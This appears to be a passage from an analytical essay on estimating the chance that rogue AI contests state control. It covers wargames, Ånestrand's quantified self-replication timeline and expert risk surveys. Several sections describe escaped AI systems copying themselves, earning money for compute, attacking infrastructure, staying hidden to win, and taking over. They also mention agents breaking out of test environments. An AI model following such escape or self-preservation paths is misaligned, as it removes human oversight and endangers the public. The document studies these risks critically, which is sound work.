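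These gaps are the players' impressions, and a former Treasury official may not know what shutdown procedures a power company has. The list is most useful as a set of questions for engineers and agencies, who can find out whether a switch or backup exists and how long it takes to work. A gap is more credible when it appears in different scenarios. Shamir and colleagues, for example, found that European officials also lacked an independent way to evaluate AI models. They had to rely on the developer's own account of its model, and in the scenario their government had publicly funded that developer.

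### How other exercises differ

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising starts earlier, in the years before a crisis. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent two governments and two technology companies racing to build very advanced AI. In each turn, every team divides its research effort among projects and chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, such as a treaty, a subsidy or a theft, without seeing what the others chose. It can also keep some moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, guided by scores for each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power.

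Teams in Intelligence Rising often stole each other's AI secrets. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the side in front to stop it from deploying its system. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, at least one party usually broke it. The strategy against rogue AI in the Robot Insurgency exercise depends on rapid cooperation between Washington and Beijing, but Intelligence Rising players mostly failed to build the necessary trust even over several simulated years.

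Unlike RAND's players, these teams can influence whether a catastrophe occurs. But the advanced AI has no moves of its own. When a team deploys it, a dice roll typically determines whether it is safe. If the rules set the chance of disaster at one in six, 43 rolls would produce about seven disasters, and that count would reflect only the odds in the rules.

The team behind the AI 2027 scenario runs a game in which a person plays the AI. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Adler describes taking that role among about a dozen players, in 30-minute rounds that each represented a few months. Dice determined the AI's values, and Adler rolled a character that put its own survival above the good of humanity. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than a human player. But a human player may overstate the abilities of 2026 AI agents, since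 METR found them weak at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary, which are skills that an experienced player has.

Few public exercises deal directly with loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has run one, described in *Responding to the Unknown*, about a possible incident at an AI company. Players first receive ambiguous intelligence and later see signs of foreign interference. The scenario raises the same attribution problem as RAND's.

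Governments have mostly published exercises on related problems, such as AI security incidents and cyberdefence. The *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, consists of two exercises on how companies and governments should work together after an AI security incident. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise whose stated purpose was to speed up the use of AI agents in cyberdefence (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). In February 2026 the British government was asked in Parliament how it coordinates its preparations for loss of control of AI. The minister's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described research programmes and mentioned no exercise. Governments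 may rehearse such crises in secret.

### Why exercises yield no probability

The Robot Insurgency script assumes both the escape and the agents' worldwide spread within a week, so no number of runs could show how likely either is. Smith and colleagues do not present the exercise as a forecast. They say it is unclear how loss of control might happen, and that they chose the subject because the potential harm is so large.

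The exercise also does not test whether a response would work, because RAND wrote both turns in advance and the agents spread regardless of what a committee had recommended a week earlier. Many players remarked that an effective response to a rogue AI system might be nearly impossible, but they based this on how far the agents had already spread in the script. Their pessimism is therefore not evidence that real systems could reach that position.

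Agreement among the four runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the groups had been independent and randomly sampled, four out of four would be compatible with only 47 per cent of such groups raising a given issue. In fact, the groups worked from nearly the same script and similar courses of action. RAND made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion, and its analysts picked out the key issues from the notes of every session. RAND invited officials who had worked on AI policy, had shown an interest in AI or had been recommended, and people who take AI crises seriously were probably more willing to spend two hours on the exercise.

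More runs do not solve this problem if they share the same bias. Intelligence Rising had more than ten times as many runs, but the three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this pushed the stories in particular directions. Groups found the game largely by word of mouth, and facilitators completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

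The choice of scenario also shapes the recommendations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), in the same RAND series, lists better biological surveillance among the capabilities that players wanted, while players facing a cyberattack asked for shutdown switches. Both requests may be sensible, but neither exercise can show which should be funded.

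Organisers and players can have their own interests. DGAP (2021), a German foreign-policy institute that designed an exercise for EU diplomats, found that policymakers who take part routinely learn to steer the outcome towards aims they already have. Lawson argues that companies use catastrophe exercises to influence legislators, and that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. He cites a 1996 RAND study whose scenario had Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. When war with Iran came, cyberattacks were Iran's least effective response, at least up to October 2026. The example shows why a vivid scenario should not raise anyone's estimate of the threat, though the study may still have been useful, since RAND was exploring a possibility.

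AI companies now hold similar exercises, according to an Axios report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI told Axios that its scenarios are "not treated as inevitable". Whatever their motives, rehearsing a catastrophe shows that the companies consider it worth preparing for, but it could still be very unlikely.

A single exercise is enough to reveal a gap in a government's preparations. For example, if no participant knows whom to call in Beijing, officials can then check whether anyone else in the government does. A government that can attribute an attack within hours and shut down selected systems is harder to contest than one that needs a week to agree on a suspect, so forecasters should lower their estimate of the chance of a contest if a government has these capabilities and raise it if they are missing.

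A different design could measure how much a capability changes officials' decisions. RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to attribute the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. If RAND randomly assigned, say, 40 comparable groups to play with or without rapid attribution, it could estimate how often groups without it mobilise against the wrong opponent.

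## Can written scenarios carry probabilities?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise begins after the attack has started. A written scenario can start earlier, with the decisions that let an AI system escape, and its author can attach a date, a quantity or a probability to each step. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) does this for AI systems that copy themselves. In its scenario, the first such systems operate outside human control in mid-2026, and there are about 100,000 copies by November 2026, so readers can now check some of its numbers.

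### How a quantified scenario is built

A quantified scenario starts with a story that branches wherever a decision or an accident could change what happens next. The author then makes a forecast for each step, such as a date or a number of systems. Each forecast should be based on a model, a calculation that someone else can rerun with different assumptions.

Ånestrand describes his approach in *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* (2025). He lists variables such as AI capabilities, security, regulation and public opinion, and writes down how each affects the others. In one example, a model leaks from an American company and a criminal uses it for mass scams. Public anger then forces the companies to improve their security, which makes the next theft harder. He also looks for "crossroads", small decisions with large consequences, such as a committee's vote on whether to shut down an AI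 that has shown worrying tendencies.

He also separated chance from ignorance. He gave a 70 per cent probability that self-copying AI would spread through the cloud before 2030, and thought the figure largely reflected the randomness of future events. He was much less sure what would follow. The copies might barely affect the world, or they might do trillions of dollars of damage and be almost impossible to shut down. He wrote that any probability he put on those effects would mostly reflect his own ignorance. This is a problem for forecasts about state control, which depend on those effects.

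His timeline branches off *AI 2027* (2025), the best-known scenario of this type. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds successive models (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) that automate programming and then AI research, until they far surpass humans. In one ending, OpenBrain races ahead of China and its AI takes over, and in the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system.

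The dates in a scenario's story can differ from those its model produces. *AI 2027* has AI that outperforms the best human programmers arriving in March 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, recalls in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the model behind it gave December 2028, and that his own median was 2030. The team had first chosen the year from Kokotajlo's personal estimate, and developed the story and the model in parallel. So a scenario's date may come from a path its authors found plausible, and their central forecast may be years later.

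### The Rogue Replication Timeline

In Ånestrand's story, a company develops the first model able to copy itself across the cloud in early 2026, and about six months later someone openly releases a model that is capable enough. Some people run it with poor safeguards, and others deliberately send it out with cryptocurrency and instructions to multiply. The copies earn money, rent more processors and start further copies. Governments go after the most harmful copies first but cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centres.

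In 2027 a stolen and more capable model, Agent-2, replaces most of the early copies. The population reaches about a million in the spring and 1.7 million by midyear. In October the far stronger Agent-4 breaks out of OpenBrain and begins to develop its successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly building an aligned superintelligence and secure hardware that denies compute to rogue systems. Agent-5 then negotiates a settlement that gives it territory in space.

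In the story, the AI therefore escapes and establishes itself within months, but takes much longer to contest state control. In 2026 the destructive copies attack power grids, water plants and ports, doing the most harm in poorer countries. Most of the attacks fail because the copies hack only about as well as human professionals.

The mid-2026 start date is the estimated date when a capable model would exist plus the estimated time it would take to become openly available. Ånestrand expects rogue systems to stay a few months behind the best closed models, as open models do. The date also depends on a developer choosing to release such a model.

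The figure of 100,000 comes from a forecast of exponential growth, in which copies spend their earnings on more copies. If 100 copies were running at the start of July, they would have to double ten times, or once every 12 days, to pass 100,000 by the start of November. Growth then slows to a tenfold rise between November and April, or one doubling every six or seven weeks.

The slowdown reflects limited compute. Ånestrand says he initially expected larger effects, but concluded that Agent-2 is too large for more than a few million copies to run. The maximum number of copies is the number of processors that rogue systems can obtain divided by the number each copy needs. With invented figures, 10 million processors at five per copy would support 2 million copies, and a model half the size would double that.

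The split by objective has the least behind it:

| Objective | Share | Copies in November 2026 | Why the share is this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | People supply starting funds, and income pays for more copies |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | States supply the starting resources |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | People give some copies unusual missions, or none |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Authorities hunt these copies hardest, but others keep joining them |

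These reasons support the order of the groups better than they support the percentages. They are also consistent with 50 per cent for money and 40 per cent for cyberwarfare, which would double the number of copies attacking infrastructure or spying for a state. Ånestrand also uses "rogue" for copies that still follow human instructions if they operate beyond anyone's control, so cyberwarfare agents that a government can recall do not belong in the count.

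### Scoring the predictions

The AI Futures Project scores a scenario by checking whether events are roughly following the story and estimating how fast they are moving compared with it. It then shifts its forecasts accordingly. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a standard programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85 per cent. By August 2026 the estimated pace was 70 to 90 per cent of that predicted, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

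The group graded its own predictions, and the result depends on how it averaged them. Seven of the 15 individual predictions for 2025 concerned compute, so the group averaged by category to keep compute from dominating, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent. A single pace also can't describe events that may never happen. The scenario had China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, and the August update marks that section as more of a miss.

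Ånestrand's dates can be adjusted in the same way. Measured from April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace would move his first rogue systems from mid-2026 to somewhere between August 2026 and January 2027. The 100,000 copies would be due between January and July 2027. He may therefore be late rather than wrong. But this allowance needs a limit, because a forecast whose dates can always be extended can never be shown to be wrong. If no wave of self-copying systems has appeared by the end of 2027, slow technical progress will be a poor explanation.

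Taken at face value, his dates for 2026 have not held up:

| Prediction | Public record in early December 2026 | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026: a model can copy itself across the cloud | Tests cover parts of the task, mostly under controlled conditions | Yes, with a full test |
| Mid-2026: the first rogue systems appear | No known case | Only if someone detects them |
| Within months: governments form teams to hunt them | No known hunt for self-copying AI | Largely, unless the teams are secret |
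| November 2026: about 100,000 copies | No sign of a population this large | Probably, because of the size |
| The 70/20/7/3 split | No known population to classify | No |
| February 2027: China steals Agent-2 | Not yet due | Perhaps, if the victim discloses it |

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, supports the second row. AI agents have already broken into systems and out of test environments, but he distinguishes both from full escape, which he still called hypothetical on 9 October. Three weeks later, Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, reported Anthropic's warning that self-replication was coming soon.

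The public record is incomplete, however. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites where agents had gathered, beyond the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used. Another group found a "fleet" of agents on a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. These agents had probed protected systems at a mapping service while trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent confirmed that they came from tests of other companies' models. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that the volunteers expect "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet". None of these agents is known to have escaped its operator's control, but if outsiders keep finding undisclosed agents, they could also be missing a few that have escaped.

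A lack of reports is stronger evidence against an event that people would probably have noticed. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that 100,000 copies are running, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that someone would have noticed them. Hearing nothing should lower the probability from 50 to about 9 per cent. If the forecaster starts with even odds on a dozen quiet copies, with only a 10 per cent chance of discovery, hearing nothing lowers it from 50 to about 47 per cent. The lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against Ånestrand's figure for November but very weak evidence against a small escape.

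His split would be hard to check even if the population existed. Police and security companies would find the copies that attack hospitals long before those that earn money quietly, so destructive copies would be overrepresented in their records.

### Why escape stories end differently

Ånestrand prepared for his timeline by comparing four published stories in which AI systems escape. He was interested in their assumptions and did not try to rank them by plausibility. His own story makes a fifth:

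| Story | Is the escape noticed? | Other rogue systems | What governments do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | No | None mentioned | The AI incites conflict between the United States and China | Engineered pathogens kill most people, and the survivors lose |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* | No | None mentioned | They try to lock down the internet, which mainly stops law-abiding operators | Humanity is gone within a month |
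| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Yes, and its developer announces it | None mentioned | The US sets up a defence programme | The AI takes demands to the president |
| *AI and Leviathan* | Yes | Several weak ones leak early | They nationalise compute and telecommunications | Rogue systems remain a minor factor |
| Rogue Replication Timeline | Yes | Many weak ones for over a year before a strong one | The US and China cooperate and restrict compute | A negotiated settlement |

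Humans lose outright in the two stories where the escape stays secret. Secrecy gives the AI time to gather compute before anyone resists, and in one story to recruit human helpers. When people notice the escape, governments have a chance to respond, but the response may not work, and a badly aimed one can do harm. The failed internet lockdown, for example, causes a worldwide recession while the AI carries on.

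In the last two stories, weak rogue systems do damage that alerts governments, which then tighten access to compute before anything stronger escapes. In Ånestrand's timeline, the constant crises create the political will for Washington and Beijing to cooperate. If the first AI to escape were also the strongest, governments would get no such warning. By this reasoning, an early escape by a weak system would raise the estimate for the escape stage but could lower the chance of a later contest, provided governments learn from it.

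The five stories differ in too many assumptions to show whether stealth decides the outcome. In both stories that end in defeat, the AI also improves very quickly and has advanced robotics. In *AI and Leviathan*, shortages of data and compute delay superintelligence for years. Isolating the effect of stealth would require rewriting a single story with only the date of discovery changed. Two defeats in five stories also don't give a base rate of 40 per cent, because the writers chose the endings and Ånestrand had read the other four stories before he wrote his own.

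### Detail and probability

A scenario can seem more likely when it explains more. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combination seem more likely.

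Readers can make the same mistake with Ånestrand's story. Suppose a reader in 2025 gave a 60 per cent chance that someone would openly release a capable enough model by mid-2026, a 50 per cent chance that its copies would then earn enough to cover their own costs, and a 40 per cent chance that they would go on to reach 100,000 by November. The chance of all three is 12 per cent. Adding a 10 per cent chance that the split by objective would be roughly right lowers the figure to 1.2 per cent, even though the split makes the story easier to picture.

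The low figure applies only to that one story. If there were 25 mutually exclusive stories of escape, each with a 1.2 per cent chance, the chance of some escape would be 30 per cent. Ånestrand points out in *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* that people who worry about AI describe a specific disaster and sceptics refute it, then the sceptics describe a specific happy future that is just as easy to refute. The useful question is what share of all possible paths ends badly, and refuting single stories doesn't answer it.

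Defenders reply that scenarios are mainly meant to make assumptions explicit. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasting, because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, wanted it to be detailed enough that critics would say it was wrong and write their own version. Lunt did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Forecasters at FutureSearch reworked the *AI 2027* model and concluded that superhuman programmers would take longer to arrive because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. That disagreement is more useful than a general one about whether AI is dangerous, because researchers can look for evidence on each obstacle.

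In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* argues that it reads like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. This is evidence that a careful author can predict the direction of AI progress. It is weaker evidence that scenarios in general are reliable, because people remember the ones that came true and forget the others. The scenario also concerns AI development, which follows fairly steady trends, whereas no comparable trend exists for how governments respond to an escaped system.

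The other benefit of a scenario is a list of signposts, events that would show whether the world is following it. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each prediction in *AI 2027* its own page, with the evidence for and against it and what would change the verdict. One of its six grades, "Not Yet Testable", keeps predictions that are not yet due from counting as hits or misses. Ånestrand's timeline would need another grade for predictions that are due but that nobody can observe.

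The forecasting question *AI Warning Signs* turns the central event of his story into a signpost. The question is whether an AI system will copy itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030 without relying on continued human control. The answer is yes only if credible sources report such a case, so copies that stay hidden would not count. Fifty copies that lasted an afternoon would be enough for a yes, although they would be little evidence of persistence.

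## What do experts and forecasters estimate, and how good are they?

None of the main surveys and forecasting tournaments has asked how likely rogue AI systems are to contest a state's control. Most have asked when very capable AI will arrive, or whether AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. The estimated probabilities range from one in a million to 70 per cent, depending on the event, the deadline and who answered.

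### How an elicitation works

The wording of a question can change the answers enormously. In a survey on existential risk published in 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, a change of wording moved people's estimates by a factor of 750,000, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), which is enough to turn 5 per cent into one in 15 million.

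A question also needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule for deciding later whether the event happened. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A question about contest would need equally detailed rules. For example, it would need to specify whether the ninety-day count starts over if a government regains control of a port for one day and then loses it again.

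Some forecasting questions are resolved by opinion, which makes the answers easy to misread. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been slow, and an early LEAP report presented their answer, 28 per cent, as the chance of slow progress. Someone certain of fast progress could still answer 28 per cent if they expected that share of the panel to call it slow. The institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

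Participants then give their own estimates before seeing anyone else's, so that a senior or confident person does not set the starting point. In most structured methods, they next exchange reasons and may revise their estimates. A Delphi study keeps this exchange anonymous, while a tournament may put people in teams and award prizes for good written arguments.

Finally, the organiser has to reduce many estimates to one. The median is the middle estimate, and it ignores how far out the others lie. The ordinary mean gives high estimates the most influence when most of the others are close to zero. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together and takes the *n*th root. It then converts the result *o* back into a probability, *o*/(1 + *o*). Here are the three rules applied to invented estimates:

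| Estimates from five forecasters | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |

In the second row, one forecaster's estimate drops from one in a thousand to one in a million. Only the geometric mean changes much, falling by three quarters. This sensitivity helps if the forecaster has good reasons for the lower figure, but hurts if the figure only means "very unlikely". A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero. The main attraction of the geometric mean is that, if all the forecasters learn the same new fact and give it the same weight, the organiser gets the same result by combining their estimates before or after they update.

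Published figures are often calculated differently, so they are not directly comparable. The tournament figures below are medians, whereas the largest recent Delphi study reports means. In one survey of AI researchers, the same answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

### The 2022 tournament and its successor

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists worked on questions about threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Participants also predicted what the other forecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored best. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

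| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. This only weakly supports the lower figures, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's forecasts. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know what their friends think.

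LEAP asked about the same scale of catastrophe in May and June 2026, but separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent after slow progress and 10 per cent after rapid progress. These figures are close to those that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave in 2022. The panels are different, so the match doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, but it suggests how much an overall risk estimate can depend on the pace of progress a forecaster assumes.

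In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, would happen by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the public 35 per cent. The two expert groups most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters therefore think serious AI accidents are likely, even though they consider a global catastrophe unlikely.

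### Surveys of researchers and risk specialists

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers it received from 2,778 of them in October 2023. The project ran another survey in 2024, but the results had not been released by October 2025.

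In the 2023 survey, random groups of respondents answered different versions of the extinction question. One group gave a median probability of 5 per cent that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would do so. This may be another case of the conjunction fallacy, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster.

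The two groups' answers differed less than their medians suggest. In the first group, 47 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, compared with 51 per cent in the second. Because people answer in round numbers, the median can double when the share giving at least 10 per cent rises from just under half to just over half. This suggests that researchers hardly distinguished between AI disasters in general and those that result from a failure of control.

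Researchers in the survey also rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent Delphi study, which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over the next five years. The most severe rating, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or equivalent harm to something such as democracy. If organisations and governments added no further safeguards, the mean estimated probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and about 17 per cent for misaligned AI,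 meaning systems that pursue unintended goals. With cost-effective safeguards, the estimates were 12 and 9 per cent.

The 21.5 per cent figure covers much more than rogue AI. The study's list of dangerous capabilities includes self-replication, weapons development, persuasion and hacking, and the harm can come from criminals or from AI systems acting on their own.

It is also hard to reconcile with LEAP, whose experts gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an event with a threshold of only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion. Some of the difference arises because the Delphi study also counted damage to rights and institutions and did not require a single event. The rest probably comes from the choice of experts and how they understood the scale.

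### Ratings of control scenarios

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to the subject of control. They divided the future of AI into 47 conditions, such as a type of race between countries or a type of technical failure. They collected 79 responses on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much it would affect security and stability. Some of the results, with scores out of 100:

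| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| AI abilities increase very fast ("fast takeoff") | 45 | 88 |
| Arms race over AI | 67 | 86 |
| AI systems seek influence | 65 | 84 |
| AI systems misinterpret human goals or pursue them harmfully | 74 | 70 |

Respondents rated influence-seeking as fairly likely and very damaging, and a sudden jump in ability as less likely but even more damaging. If they were right, governments would be more likely to face several influence-seeking systems that improve over years than one system that becomes overwhelmingly capable in weeks. That would give them more time to respond.

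The likelihood scores are relative ratings, not probabilities. Respondents scored the arrival of advanced AI at 42 for within 20 years, 66 for 20 to 40 years and 43 for after more than 40 years. These periods do not overlap, so their probabilities could add up to no more than 100 per cent, but the scores add up to 151. A score of 65 for influence-seeking means that respondents found it more likely than most of the other conditions, not that they expected it in 65 futures out of 100. Kilian and colleagues used the scores to build scenarios and did not intend them as predictions.

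### What follows for state control

The events in these studies overlap only partly with the four stages of escape, persistence, contest and displacement:

| Who answered | Event | Central estimate | Relation to the four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | Could follow displacement, or happen without any contest |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% | Mostly displacement, but includes a gradual handover |
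| Delphi experts, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause catastrophic harm by 2030 | 21.5% | Possible at any stage, or through human misuse |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 | 62% | Possible at any stage, or through an ordinary accident |

A rogue AI would have to contest a state's control before displacing it, so an estimate of the chance that rogue AI permanently disempowers people would set a minimum for the chance of a contest somewhere. The researchers' 10 per cent is the nearest figure, but it includes cases in which people hand over control gradually or AI kills them without a struggle, and excluding those would lower it by a large and unknown amount. For instance, an AI system that secretly released a pathogen could kill most people without ever having controlled a port or a power grid. The figure also covers the whole world and all future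 time, so it sets no useful minimum for one country by 2035.

A low estimate of the chance of extinction does not imply a low chance of losing control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that losing control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse. A superforecaster could give extinction a 0.38 per cent chance and still think it likely that some escaped system will persist for years.

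Only some of the arguments behind the tournament forecasts also apply to whether AI could contest state control. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. This lowers the probability of extinction but doesn't affect whether an AI could paralyse a country's payments. Sceptics also argued that people would defend themselves and that AI might improve security, while their opponents argued that people will put AI in charge of critical systems because it is more efficient. These arguments apply to both extinction and contests for state control.

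The question about smaller disasters gives a loose upper limit on the probability of a contest, but only for large contests. Losing the ports of a major economy for four months would probably cost more than $100 billion, so the probability of a contest on that scale should be no higher than the 62 per cent that LEAP's experts gave for any such event. A contest over one region's water supply might fall below both thresholds.

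The *AI Warning Signs* question about self-copying is more directly relevant than any of these, but it stops at escape.

### How forecasters did on AI progress

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

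Forecasters overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they do not always expect too little from technology. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

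Forecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress, but they may still be underestimating it. In spring 2026 LEAP's panellists predicted how long the software tasks that an AI model could complete 80 per cent of the time would be by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model before the survey closed. Superforecasters have changed their forecasts the most. In 2022 they expected slower progress than the experts did, but their median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work is now 2047, against the experts' 2050.

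If the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated the pace of AI progress, their risk estimates were probably somewhat too low as well, but correcting the error would not bring them into line with the experts. After the tournament, many participants gave a second estimate on the assumption that human-level AI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

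### Why short-range skill may not carry over

Forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't use their track records to choose between the groups.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. A good score can therefore reflect a habit of expecting little change. That habit is useful for most questions, but the two sides disagree about whether it applies to rogue AI.

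Low probabilities are also very hard to test. Superforecasters put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 per cent, and AI experts put it at 0.35 per cent. If no catastrophe happens by then, that outcome will be consistent with both estimates. Even if 0.35 per cent were the correct probability for every question in an independent set, the set would need about 850 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one event, and nobody has that many comparable questions.

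Forecasts about escape and persistence would be easier to test because they concern smaller, more probable events with nearer deadlines, such as whether police will still be finding copies of an escaped system three months after the first seizure. Results on a few dozen of these questions would be better evidence of a forecaster's judgement about rogue AI than results on questions about mathematics benchmarks.

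### How the choice of respondents changes the result

The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who fear AI are more likely to attend a talk about its dangers. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

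Saeri and colleagues face a similar problem. They recruited partly through a public self-nomination form, and participants rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. People who specialise in misaligned AI probably worry about it more than most. Kilian and colleagues approached AI safety forums and existential risk conferences, which may also have drawn participants who were more worried than most.

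AI Impacts took more precautions. It wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered payment and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Only 15 per cent responded, so the risk of bias remained. But Grace reports in her *FAQ* on the survey's methods that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent, so worried specialists did not produce the headline figure. The figure could still be inaccurate, because people who have hardly thought about a question may choose 5 per cent to mean "unlikely but possible".

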